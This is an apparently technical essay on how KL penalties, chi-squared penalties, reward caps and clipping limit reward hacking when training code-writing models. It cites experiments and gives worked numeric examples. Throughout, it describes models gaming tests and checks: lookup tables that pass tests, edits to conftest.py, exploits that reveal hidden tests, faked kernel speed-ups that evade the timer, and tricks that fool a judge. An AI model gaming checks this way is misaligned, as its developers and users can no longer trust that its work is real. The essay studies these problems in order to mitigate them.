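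|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 61 | 39 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 13.9 |

The last row shows that a weaker reward for tests helps. A weight of zero would help even more, because the AI model would then divide its effort equally, as the user wants. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an incentive also increases the worker's total effort, and the employer has to balance that gain against the neglect of unrewarded tasks. In Wang and Huang's model, total effort is fixed, so a reward can only divert it. Their model can explain why unscored qualities suffer, but it can't help a developer decide how weak a reward should be, since it gives no reason to reward tests at all.

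"Too little" also means less than the user's ideal division would give, so structure can receive too little even if the amount it receives doesn't decline during training. If the budget in the third row grew from 100 to 300 units, structure would receive 60, more than its ideal share of the smaller budget. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) separates the two effects in a related model, where the reward determines the mixture of qualities in the output and a larger computing budget only scales it up. More capable models may write better-structured code than their predecessors and still neglect structure relative to passing tests.

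Wang and Huang expect the neglect to worsen as models gain tools, because every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. Ten tools make up to 45 such pairs and twenty make up to 190, so the share of qualities that gets scored shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. This count treats every quality as equally important, but a few interactions may account for most of the harm.

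### Do the qualities of code compete?

The result depends on a fixed budget and on each unit of effort improving only one quality. Wang and Huang concede that effort on one quality can also improve related ones, which would reduce the neglect but not remove it. If effort on structure raises the test score as much as it improves structure, then with λ = 0.5 and the evaluation's weight at 1, structure receives 69 units. The user would choose 80, so the shortfall is 11 units instead of 30.

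Clear structure probably helps tests pass when an agent works on the same codebase for hours and has to build on its own earlier code. It helps less when a model writes one short function and never returns to it. Some good habits, such as using descriptive variable names, take almost no effort in either case, so trying to pass the tests would divert little effort from them.

A policy has a fixed total probability to distribute, so making some programs more likely makes others less likely. Whether clear code becomes more or less likely depends on whether it passes more often than other code. Suppose that 44 of the 100 date programs have a clear structure, including 12 of the 20 that pass. If training removes the failing programs and keeps the proportions among the passing ones, the clear share rises from 44% to 60%. If only 5 of the 20 passing programs are clear, it falls to 25%. In general,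 slightly strengthening the reward under a KL penalty raises the average of an unscored quality if that quality and the reward are positively correlated across the policy's programs, and lowers it if the correlation is negative. This correlation plays the same role as C12 in the economists' formula, but with the opposite sign. A developer could estimate the correlation before training by having people grade a sample of programs, but it may change as the policy starts to write different ones.

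### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

A model receives no wages and is not risk-averse, so training has no counterpart to the risk premium that lowered the programmer's best rate even when her tasks were independent. Noisy rewards can still make the updates less accurate, but this is an estimation problem that more samples can reduce. Harm to unmeasured work is therefore the only one of the two economic reasons for a weak incentive that still applies.

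An employee can also read her contract and think of a trick that nobody has tried. Training, by contrast, can reinforce a lookup table only after the policy produces one, so a hack that the reference model almost never writes may stay rare for a long time. The difference is less clear for models that reason about their situation, like the one METR caught using exploits to reveal hidden tests. Wang and Huang reply that their theory only requires a model to behave *as if* it were maximizing something. That reasonably describes behaviour under one reward, but it doesn't guarantee that λ will stay the same when the developer changes the reward.

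The reference model's habits take the place of the programmer's unpaid motivation. If the reference model usually writes clear code, a weak incentive leaves much of that habit intact. If it writes tangled code, a weak incentive preserves that habit too, just as a low bonus doesn't improve the structure of the code when the programmer doesn't care about it. A programmer whose bonus falls can go back to tidying her code the next day, but a model that has lost a habit in training won't recover it just because the reward becomes weaker. Something else has to restore the habit, such as a penalty for distance from the reference model.

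Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that what people bring to a contract matters more than its incentives. They imagine paying someone for every box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind by breaking it. A robot with the same reward would ignore the vase. They conclude that AI systems will need to be able to work out implied terms from a community's norms and count violations as losses. This is a conjecture, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still calls the implications of incomplete contracts for language models underexplored.

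Language models have since narrowed the gap between the robot and the mover, because they learn from text in which people criticize each other's code. A model may well have learned that deleting a failing test is not an acceptable way to fix a bug. But a reward based only on the remaining tests doesn't penalize the model for ignoring that knowledge, so how much it still guides the model after training depends largely on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.

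## Charging the model for drifting from its starting point

A KL penalty penalizes drift from the reference model, so a change in the policy improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than it increases the penalty. Raising the penalty's weight, β, has the same effect on the best policy as shrinking the reward, which makes this technique the closest counterpart to the economists' low-powered incentive. In simple cases, its effect is easy to calculate exactly.

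### The best policy under a penalty

Let p0(x) be the probability that the reference model writes program x, p(x) the policy's probability of writing it, and r(x) its reward. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p(x)/p0(x)) over the programs that the policy writes, and natural logarithms make the unit a nat. The developer wants the policy that maximizes

Σ p(x)·r(x) − β·Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/p0(x))

The solution multiplies each program's original probability by exp(r(x)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

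p*(x) = p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms, which gives r(x) = β·ln(p*(x)/p0(x)) + β·ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β·ln Z − β·(KL divergence of p from p*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when p equals p*.

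In the date-parser example, 18 of 100 programs are correct, 2 are lookup tables that also pass, and 80 fail. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each passing program by exp(2), about 7.39, and leaves the failing ones unchanged. The passing programs then have a total weight of 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48, and the failing ones 0.80. Dividing 1.48 by the combined weight of 2.28 gives a pass rate of 65%.

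| β | Programs that pass | Correct | Lookup tables | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 18% | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 4% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 58% | 6.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 88% | 9.7% | 1.45 |
| 0.04 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 1.61 |

Lookup tables become more common as β falls, but they still make up one in ten of the programs that pass. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, derives the general rule that the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs changes only by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β). Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference model. The same algebra applies to programs. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the multiplier, but the multiplier is still the same for all passing programs.

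Without a penalty, the reward doesn't determine this ratio. A policy that writes only lookup tables and one that writes only correct parsers both earn an average reward of 1, so the mixture that training produces depends on chance and on which programs are easiest to learn. In theory even a tiny β breaks the tie in favour of the reference model's mixture, although a real training run may stop well before reaching it.

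The overall quality of the code can change even if the mixture among passing programs stays the same. In the earlier example, 44 of the 100 date programs had a clear structure, and removing every failing program changed that share to 60% or 25%, depending on whether 12 or 5 of the 20 passing programs were clear. With β = 0.5, the share changes only to 53% or 33%, so the penalty reduces a decline but doesn't prevent it.

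### When only a hack can pass

The penalty protects much less on tasks that no honest program can pass, such as some of the flawed problems on which Gabor and colleagues saw agents hard-code answers. Suppose a mistake in the date tests makes every correct parser fail, and only the 2 lookup tables pass. With β = 0.5, lookup tables grow from 2% of the output to 13%. With β = 0.2 they reach 75%, and with β = 0.04 they make up almost all of it.

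A larger β, about 1.06, would keep the lookup tables below 5% on this broken task, but it would also limit the pass rate on the original date task to 39%. A developer who knew which tasks were broken could use different values for them, but she could also just repair or delete those tasks.

Rarity is a weak defence too. At β = 0.04 the multiplier is exp(25), about 72 billion. If the reference model writes a certain hack once in a million attempts and nothing else passes, the best policy still produces that hack almost every time. Training may never come across so rare a hack, but in that case the penalty contributes very little to preventing the hack.

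### Early evidence from learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy drifts during training against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. They called the large model's score the gold reward and used it to check whether the policies had really improved.

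The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed the curve

d·(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold rewards. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

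The KL penalty was zero in most of these experiments. When Gao and his co-authors varied it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. At any given distance, it raised the score used in training but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. The researchers warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how quickly the policy can move away from its own recent versions, and this seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did.

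They also caution against using KL divergence to measure how strongly a policy has been optimized, since a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Hacks in code can be changes of this kind. For example, a policy that rewrites the test file on one task in a hundred may diverge little on average from a reference model that never does.

Later work supports the shape of the curve more clearly than the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn directly from preference data, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of preference data. In *ODIN* (2024), a larger β stopped models from gaming the reward with ever longer answers, but the models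 also won fewer comparisons because they stayed so close to their starting point.

The strongest evidence that a penalty can do more than early stopping comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They stopped every run early, with or without a penalty, and compared the models' answers with reference answers. A model with 3 billion parameters won 52.8% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. A model half that size won 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without. If the penalty only ended training sooner, stopping every run early should have removed this difference. However, they tuned the penalty strength for each model size, which gives the penalized runs some advantage.

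They also tested *reference resets*, in which the developer regularly replaces the reference model with the current policy. On a summarization task, a model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons, against 62.2% with a fixed penalty, and no fixed β that they tried matched it. The formula above doesn't predict this advantage. Under the formula, two rounds with β = 0.5 multiply a passing program's probability by exp(2) twice, which is the same as one round with β = 0.25, so resets should do no better than a weaker penalty. But the formula describes the best policy, and real training can produce a quite different one.

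### Rewards with extreme values

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some rewards a KL penalty offers no protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper defines the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the penalty helps depends on how often the reference model's outputs have extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* if it falls at least exponentially fast.

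With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. In the proof, such a policy is constructed by raising the probability of rewards above a very high threshold t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average, because rewards above t now occur with probability c/t. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew, and it shrinks towards zero as t increases.

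For example, suppose the reward is measured speed-up, and the reference model's programs exceed a speed-up of t with probability 1/t^1.5, so their average speed-up is 3. Raising the share of programs above 1,000 to 1% adds about 0.05 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. Raising the share above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 adds about 0.0001 nats. Each change increases the average speed-up by more than 10. If the extreme values come from programs that defeat the timer, the average reward rises sharply while nearly all the other programs are no faster than before.

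The result for light tails is more reassuring, because a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the developer can make the true value as high as she likes by lowering β towards zero. Kwa and his co-authors concede that this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. They examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would drift by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

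Most code metrics have an upper limit. Pass/fail rewards, pass rates and coverage cannot exceed 1, and a reward that subtracts a point for each analyzer warning cannot exceed zero. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But raw speed-up can reach thousands or millions when the measured time is close to zero. The timer's resolution limits it in principle, but that limit is too high to be of much use.

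The reassuring theorem doesn't cover pass/fail rewards either. It assumes that the true value has no upper limit and that errors are independent of the true value, but a false pass is a large error that occurs when the true value is low. For pass/fail rewards, the theorems therefore rule out one kind of disaster but guarantee nothing else.

Some developers let β vary automatically to hold the KL divergence at a target. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this works badly when errors are heavy-tailed. At a fixed divergence, a policy can make its hacks more extreme only if it makes them rarer or lets its other outputs get worse. Once the average reward is large, letting the other outputs get worse sacrifices less reward.

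### Experiments on code

There is little direct evidence about KL penalties in code training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with a KL penalty weight of β = 0 or β = 0.005, and measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench. However, their rewards came from the model's own confidence instead of test results, and a model can easily become more confident without writing better programs.

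| Confidence reward | Peak, β = 0 | End, β = 0 | Peak, β = 0.005 | End, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of predictions from a uniform guess | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Low uncertainty about each token | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

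The first row overstates the benefit, because the penalized run ended at step 80 and the other at step 200. In the second row, the penalized model finished lower than the unpenalized one. The penalty also changed the kind of failure. In three of the four cases, the models trained without it ended up with answers of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum length, while those trained with it shortened their answers to little more than 1,000 tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter code model, the penalty slowed the loss of variety in the answers but did not substantially improve final accuracy. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty delays the collapse without preventing it. Their GRPO run on test results with no penalty didn't collapse, but they report no comparison of β values for that reward.

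In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on contest problems at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. They left the testing environment open to three hacks. One used conftest.py, a file that Python's test runner loads automatically and that can change how the tests behave. The prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them.

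All four learned to hack at most of these settings, though one run with a 32-billion-parameter model later stopped. These values of β are very small. Even at β = 0.02, with a reward of 1 for passing, the formula for the best policy would multiply a hack's probability by exp(50). The researchers had also removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, so honest solutions probably passed rarely, which is when the penalty protects least. The experiment shows that penalties of this size do not reliably protect against tampering, but a β near 0.5 might give a different result.

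At β = 0.02, the penalty also made the 32-billion-parameter model more likely to write out reasoning about an honest algorithm and then submit a hack. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the hack. Another possible explanation is that the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the program, so changing only the few tokens that carry out the hack incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning too. If so, a stronger penalty could make hacks harder to notice by monitoring the reasoning.

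*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the most promising result. It applies the penalty only to the prompt. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even in the prompt. The method penalizes changes to the predictions within the prompt and leaves the model free to change its answers. On three reward-hacking tasks, models trained this way hacked less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and were at least as accurate.

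The theory of the best policy can't explain this, since a model could in principle keep all its predictions about the prompt and still answer only with hacks. The paper's explanation is that models learn to hack partly by coming to represent the task differently. As evidence, it shows that copying internal activations for the prompt from one model to another can transfer or reduce hacking. Three tasks are too few to tell whether the method would work in large-scale code training. If it did, it would be attractive because the developer would get the protection without giving up learning.

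### Why many developers leave the penalty out

Ackermann and colleagues report that recent training on rule-based rewards, such as checking an answer against the known one, has generally dropped the KL penalty. They cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples, though Kimi's developers kept a penalty to stabilize training. Jin and colleagues used β = 0 by default in their code experiments, *ExecCritic* used it for its test-writing agent, and Golechha and colleagues chose it for the runs after their comparison. DeepSeek-R1 kept a small penalty. These examples don't show what share of code models are trained without a KL term, but doing so is now an ordinary choice.

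The main arguments against penalizing drift from the starting model are that the penalty slows learning, holds the policy close to a model that may be weak, and may not improve the result. The penalty limits learning most on hard tasks. If 1% of programs pass at the start, the best policy with a penalty weight of β = 0.5 passes only 7% of the time. Computing the penalty also requires running the starting model on every sampled program.

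How much a penalty helps or hurts depends on how easily the reward can be fooled. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school math problems with two rewards. One compared the final answer with the correct one, and the other was a score from a small language model acting as a judge.

| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
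| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. When the judge was used without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy collapsed. Models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and tags. Leaving out the penalty is reasonable with a thorough test suite in a well-protected sandbox, which resembles the exact check, but risky with a suite that a model can edit or look up, which resembles the judge.

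Benchmark comparisons like this one immediately reflect the learning that a penalty prevents, but they don't measure any readability or ease of change that it preserves. A developer who chooses β by benchmark score will therefore tend to set it too low to protect unmeasured qualities like these.

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the drift penalty with *gradient regularization*, which penalizes the size of the gradient. The gradient sets the direction and strength of the next update. This favours policies whose reward changes little when the model's weights change slightly, and the researchers argue that rewards are more accurate for such policies. Gradient regularization had the highest accuracy in all four rows, between 41.0% and 75.7%. They warn that it could also favour a wrong answer whose reward is equally stable. In code, a trick that makes any program pass might be an example.

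### A steeper charge for unusual programs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the penalty but replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of p(x)/p0(x), while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If training makes a program 100 times more likely, that program adds 4.6 to the KL divergence and 99 to the chi-squared divergence, each weighted by how often the policy writes it. Chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes programs that were rare under the reference model much more heavily than KL divergence does.

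They use this measure to prove a lower limit on true quality. Let c be the correlation between the metric and the true value across the reference model's outputs, which must be positive. Measure gains in standard deviations of the reference model's scores. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c)·(metric gain − √((1 − c²)·chi-squared divergence))

In the date-parser example, let the true value be 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, so c is about 0.94. The table compares two policies that both pass 65% of the time. One keeps the reference model's mixture of passing programs, and the other gets its whole improvement from lookup tables.

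| | Original mixture | All gains from lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 58% | 18% |
| Lookup tables | 6.5% | 47% |
| KL divergence | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.26 | 10.3 |
| Guaranteed share of correct programs | 48% | 18% |

The hacking policy's KL divergence from the starting model is two and a half times the other policy's, but its chi-squared divergence is eight times as large. The guaranteed lower bound for the other policy is 48% correct programs, somewhat below the actual 58%. For the hacking policy, the lower bound is no improvement over the starting model, which matches its actual result.

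The new penalty need not reduce learning on a task like this. The policy with the highest guarantee passes every time and keeps the original mixture. It is guaranteed to write at least 71% correct programs, and actually writes 90%. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the metric is a poor guide. If c were 0.5, perhaps because the true value also included readability, the guaranteed gain for the first policy would fall from 0.78 to 0.30 standard deviations. Estimating c requires grading a sample of the reference model's programs for the qualities that the reward leaves out. On a broken task where only hacks pass, c is not positive, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

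Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure in five environments, none of which involved writing code. In the language model environment, they used a larger reward model as the true value. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered its score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, but the chi-squared results varied less.

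The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the policies reach each situation, as well as what they do in it. With this comparison, the chi-squared penalty raised the true score from −72.6 thousand to −47.6 thousand, while a KL penalty on individual choices did not improve it. The two comparisons are identical for a model that writes one program and stops, but they differ for an agent that edits a codebase over hundreds of steps, because a series of individually ordinary edits can leave the code in a state that the reference model would hardly ever have produced.

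## Capping and clipping graded scores such as speed-up

A reward cap keeps the incentive at full strength up to a chosen score and removes it above that, whereas a KL penalty weakens the incentive at every score. Caps are most useful for metrics with no natural ceiling. Speed-up is the clearest example, and others are the length of comments or documentation and the number of analyzer warnings removed, which can be far higher for a program that starts with 400 warnings than for one that starts with 4. Coverage stops at 100%, but a developer may still want to stop rewarding it at 85% if only contrived tests would reach the remaining lines.

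Let m be the metric and c the cap. A *hard cap* sets the reward to min(m, c). A *smooth saturating reward*, such as c·(1 − exp(−m/c)), rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards c. *Stepped tiers* give a few fixed rewards for reaching set milestones. Many developers also use the logarithm of the speed-up, which restrains the reward less than any of these because each doubling of speed adds the same amount, so the reward grows slowly but never levels off.

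### One faked result among eight programs

Suppose a policy writes eight programs to replace a slow function, and all eight pass the tests. Seven are timed correctly, with speed-ups between 0.9 and 2.4. The eighth tricks the timer and scores 50. The table shows each program's GRPO advantage under four rewards. The tiered reward is 1 for a correct program, 2 for a speed-up above 1.05 and 3 for a speed-up above 1.5.

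| Measured speed-up | Raw speed-up | Logarithm | Hard cap at 3 | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.41 | −0.72 | −1.09 | −1.51 |
| 1.0 | −0.41 | −0.63 | −0.95 | −1.51 |
| 1.1 | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 1.3 | −0.39 | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.30 |
| 1.6 | −0.37 | −0.25 | −0.09 | +0.90 |
| 2.0 | −0.34 | −0.07 | +0.48 | +0.90 |
| 2.4 | −0.32 | +0.08 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| 50 (faked) | +2.64 | +2.56 | +1.91 | +0.90 |

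When the reward is the raw speed-up, the update reinforces only the program that faked a 50× speed-up. It discourages the honest 2.4× program almost as much as the one that made the function slower. Faking 500× instead would change very little, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65. The fake mainly distorts the comparison among the honest programs, whose advantages span only 0.09 without a cap and 2.14 with one.

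The cap limits how much one bad measurement can distort the update, but the fake still has the highest advantage in the group. Under the tiers, it ties for the highest with three honest programs. The cap matters more if the developer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the fake's advantage is then its distance from the mean, which is 42.5 without the cap and 1.3 with it.

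The cap similarly limits the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty. With β = 1, training on raw speed-up would multiply the odds of the fake relative to the 2.4× program by exp(47.6), or about 4.7 × 10²⁰. The cap reduces that factor to exp(0.6), or about 1.8. A cap also rules out the catastrophe that Kwa et al. proved possible for heavy-tailed rewards.

### What a cap gives up

If all eight programs on an easier task are honest and run between 3.2 and 9 times as fast as the original, a cap at 3 gives them all a reward of 3. The model then learns nothing from the group, just as when every program passes its tests. If only some programs exceed the cap, the model still learns to reach 3×, but not to go further.

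A cap can help preserve qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as readability. Suppose one program is easy to read and runs 3.2 times as fast, while another is hard to read because its loops are expanded by hand, but runs 6 times as fast. The raw reward is higher for the second program. A reward capped at 3× is the same for both, so which one the trained model writes can depend on which the reference model was more likely to write. Some pressure towards faster code remains, because a program that averages 3.2× will occasionally measure below 3× on a noisy machine.

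A smooth saturating reward avoids the sudden loss of signal, but it may have little capping effect in GRPO. If half the programs in a group reach 20× and the other half 30×, the formula above with c = 3 gives rewards of 2.996 and 3.000. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for the raw speed-ups.

Reward clipping became well known through DeepMind's Atari-playing agents. Scores differ enormously between games, so the 2013 agent counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, which allowed the same training settings for every game. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but after clipping both are worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2016 that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Capping the reward for code speed-up can do the same. Suppose one policy always achieves 3×, and another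 achieves 10× half the time and 1× otherwise. The second has the higher average speed-up (5.5 against 3), but with a cap at 3, the first has the higher average reward (3 against 2).

### Clipping rewards and clipping probability ratios

The limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update is also called clipping, but it has a different purpose. If ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the objective uses the smaller of

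ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)·A

where A is the advantage and *clip* replaces any value outside the stated range with the nearest limit. A common setting is ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.28. When A is positive, the objective stops rising once the token has become 28% more likely.

Ratio clipping does not change A, so the faked program keeps its advantage of 2.64. Each batch starts from the updated policy, so the increases compound, and ten rounds of 28% growth would make a token almost 12 times as likely. Ratio clipping therefore makes the policy learn a hack more slowly, whereas a reward cap changes the reward for the hack.

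In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write *GPU kernels*, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. To keep sharp jumps in reward from dominating, they subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and clipped the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justified the limit by saying a 1.5× speed-up is already a significant improvement, but the clipped value is measured in standard deviations, not multiples of speed.

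The order of the steps matters because the fake inflates the mean and standard deviation before its score is clipped. For the eight programs above, clipping lowers the fake's score from 2.64 to 1.5 but leaves the honest programs bunched between −0.41 and −0.32. GRPO then standardizes rewards within the group, which returns the fake to 2.64 if both standardizations use the same group. Capping the speed-up itself, before any averaging, avoids the problem. Li and colleagues did not report a run without clipping, so their results do not show how much clipping helped.

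### Ceilings in preference training

More direct evidence comes from training on human preferences, where the reward is a learned model's score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares runs with different upper limits on this reward. A lower limit substantially reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the score used in training while the model's answers won more comparisons.

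Below the ceiling, the best results came from rewards that rose steeply at the start of training and levelled off gradually. One way to get this is an S-shaped function centred on the reference model's score, because it is steepest where the policy begins. A curve that started flat and levelled off abruptly gave lower win rates early on and more hacking later. For speed-up, this suggests making the reward steepest around 1×, where most of a new model's programs are.

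However, the comparison with code is loose. A learned reward model tends to become less reliable as its scores rise, so a ceiling removes the range with the most errors. But a timer can measure a genuine 20× speed-up as accurately as a 2× one.

### Training runs on GPU kernels

Developers most often train on speed with kernels, and most of the recent runs flatten the reward in some way. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison in *CUDA Agent*. They trained a large ByteDance model on 6,000 tasks, each asking for a faster version of an operation written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. PyTorch can run the operation as written or first optimize it with torch.compile. A wrong kernel earned −1 and a correct one 1. The reward rose to 2 if the kernel took at least 5% less time than the operation as written, and to 3 if it also beat torch.compile by that margin.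 They compared this with a reward equal to the raw speed-up over torch.compile, with −1 for wrong kernels. The table gives the results on 250 test tasks.

| Reward in training | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speed-up over torch.compile (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Tiers | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The tiers gave no extra reward for going beyond the 5% margin, yet the model trained on them wrote faster kernels on average. Dai and colleagues explain that raw speed-up suffers from outliers and favours kernels that are easy to accelerate. Under raw speed-up, a model can raise its average reward by doing very well on a few easy tasks, while the tiers reward it for beating the compiler on as many tasks as possible. This is strong evidence against raw speed-up, but it doesn't show that tiers are better than a cap, because Dai and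 colleagues did not train a model on capped speed-up. They also measured only correctness and speed, so the effect on readability is unknown.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a hard cap in *Dr. Kernel*, where a correct kernel earns 1 plus its speed-up, counted up to 3×. They chose the cap to stop rare timing errors from producing huge rewards, and because current models seldom exceed 3× on such tasks. Results from *CUDA-L1* suggest that a cap at this level would rarely affect the reward. Its final kernels had a median speed-up of 1.42×, and three quarters were at or below 2.25×. The average was 3.12× because a few kernels were very fast, with the fastest reaching 120×.

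The cap did not address a second problem, which Liu and colleagues call *lazy optimization*. In one case, the model wrote a new kernel for a simple summation and left all the heavy computation to PyTorch. During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as the original kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. This is partly because a correct kernel that saves no time already earns a reward of 2 out of a possible 4, and a 1.2× speed-up adds only 0.2. The researchers responded by adding rewards based on profiling, which records where a program spends its time, to favour kernels that remove bottlenecks.

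Other developers reward the logarithm of the speed-up. In *DRTriton*, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026) tried the logarithm and powers of the speed-up, and found that the logarithm worked best. Their algorithm gives each correct program a weight proportional to exp(reward/λ), where λ is a setting. With a logarithmic reward, the weight is proportional to the speed-up to the power 1/λ. At λ = 1, the faked program in the example would get practically all of the weight if the reward were the raw speed-up, and would still get 83% with the logarithm.

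*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) adds a cap to the logarithm, so speed-ups beyond 16× earn no extra reward. The higher limit makes sense because the baseline is a sequential CPU program, which a GPU can beat by a wide margin. A sensible cap therefore depends on both the baseline and the model's ability.

Capping the score helps little while hardly any programs work. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) bounds its speed reward to keep timing noise from outweighing correctness, but reports that the reward's overall scale mattered less than whether the model got any usable signal when successes were rare. It gives partial credit for code that compiles and does not normalize rewards.

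### Good and faked results at the top of the scale

One objection to caps is that developers most need to tell good work from fakes among the highest scores. *CUDA-L1* reports examples of both. For one task, the original code multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix in full, although nearly all the entries of a diagonal matrix are zero. The model instead scaled each row of the other matrix, which made the code 64 times as fast. But in an early version of the training, 82 of the 250 kernels moved their work to parallel streams that the timer did not monitor. This produced an apparent overall speed-up of 18×, with no real change in performance.

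With a cap at 3, the real 64× improvement and an 18× fake would get the same maximum reward. The cap would hinder the discovery of better algorithms, which may be the most valuable thing such training can achieve. Raw speed-up also rewards both real and fake improvements, so someone has to inspect the program or repair the measurement to tell them apart.

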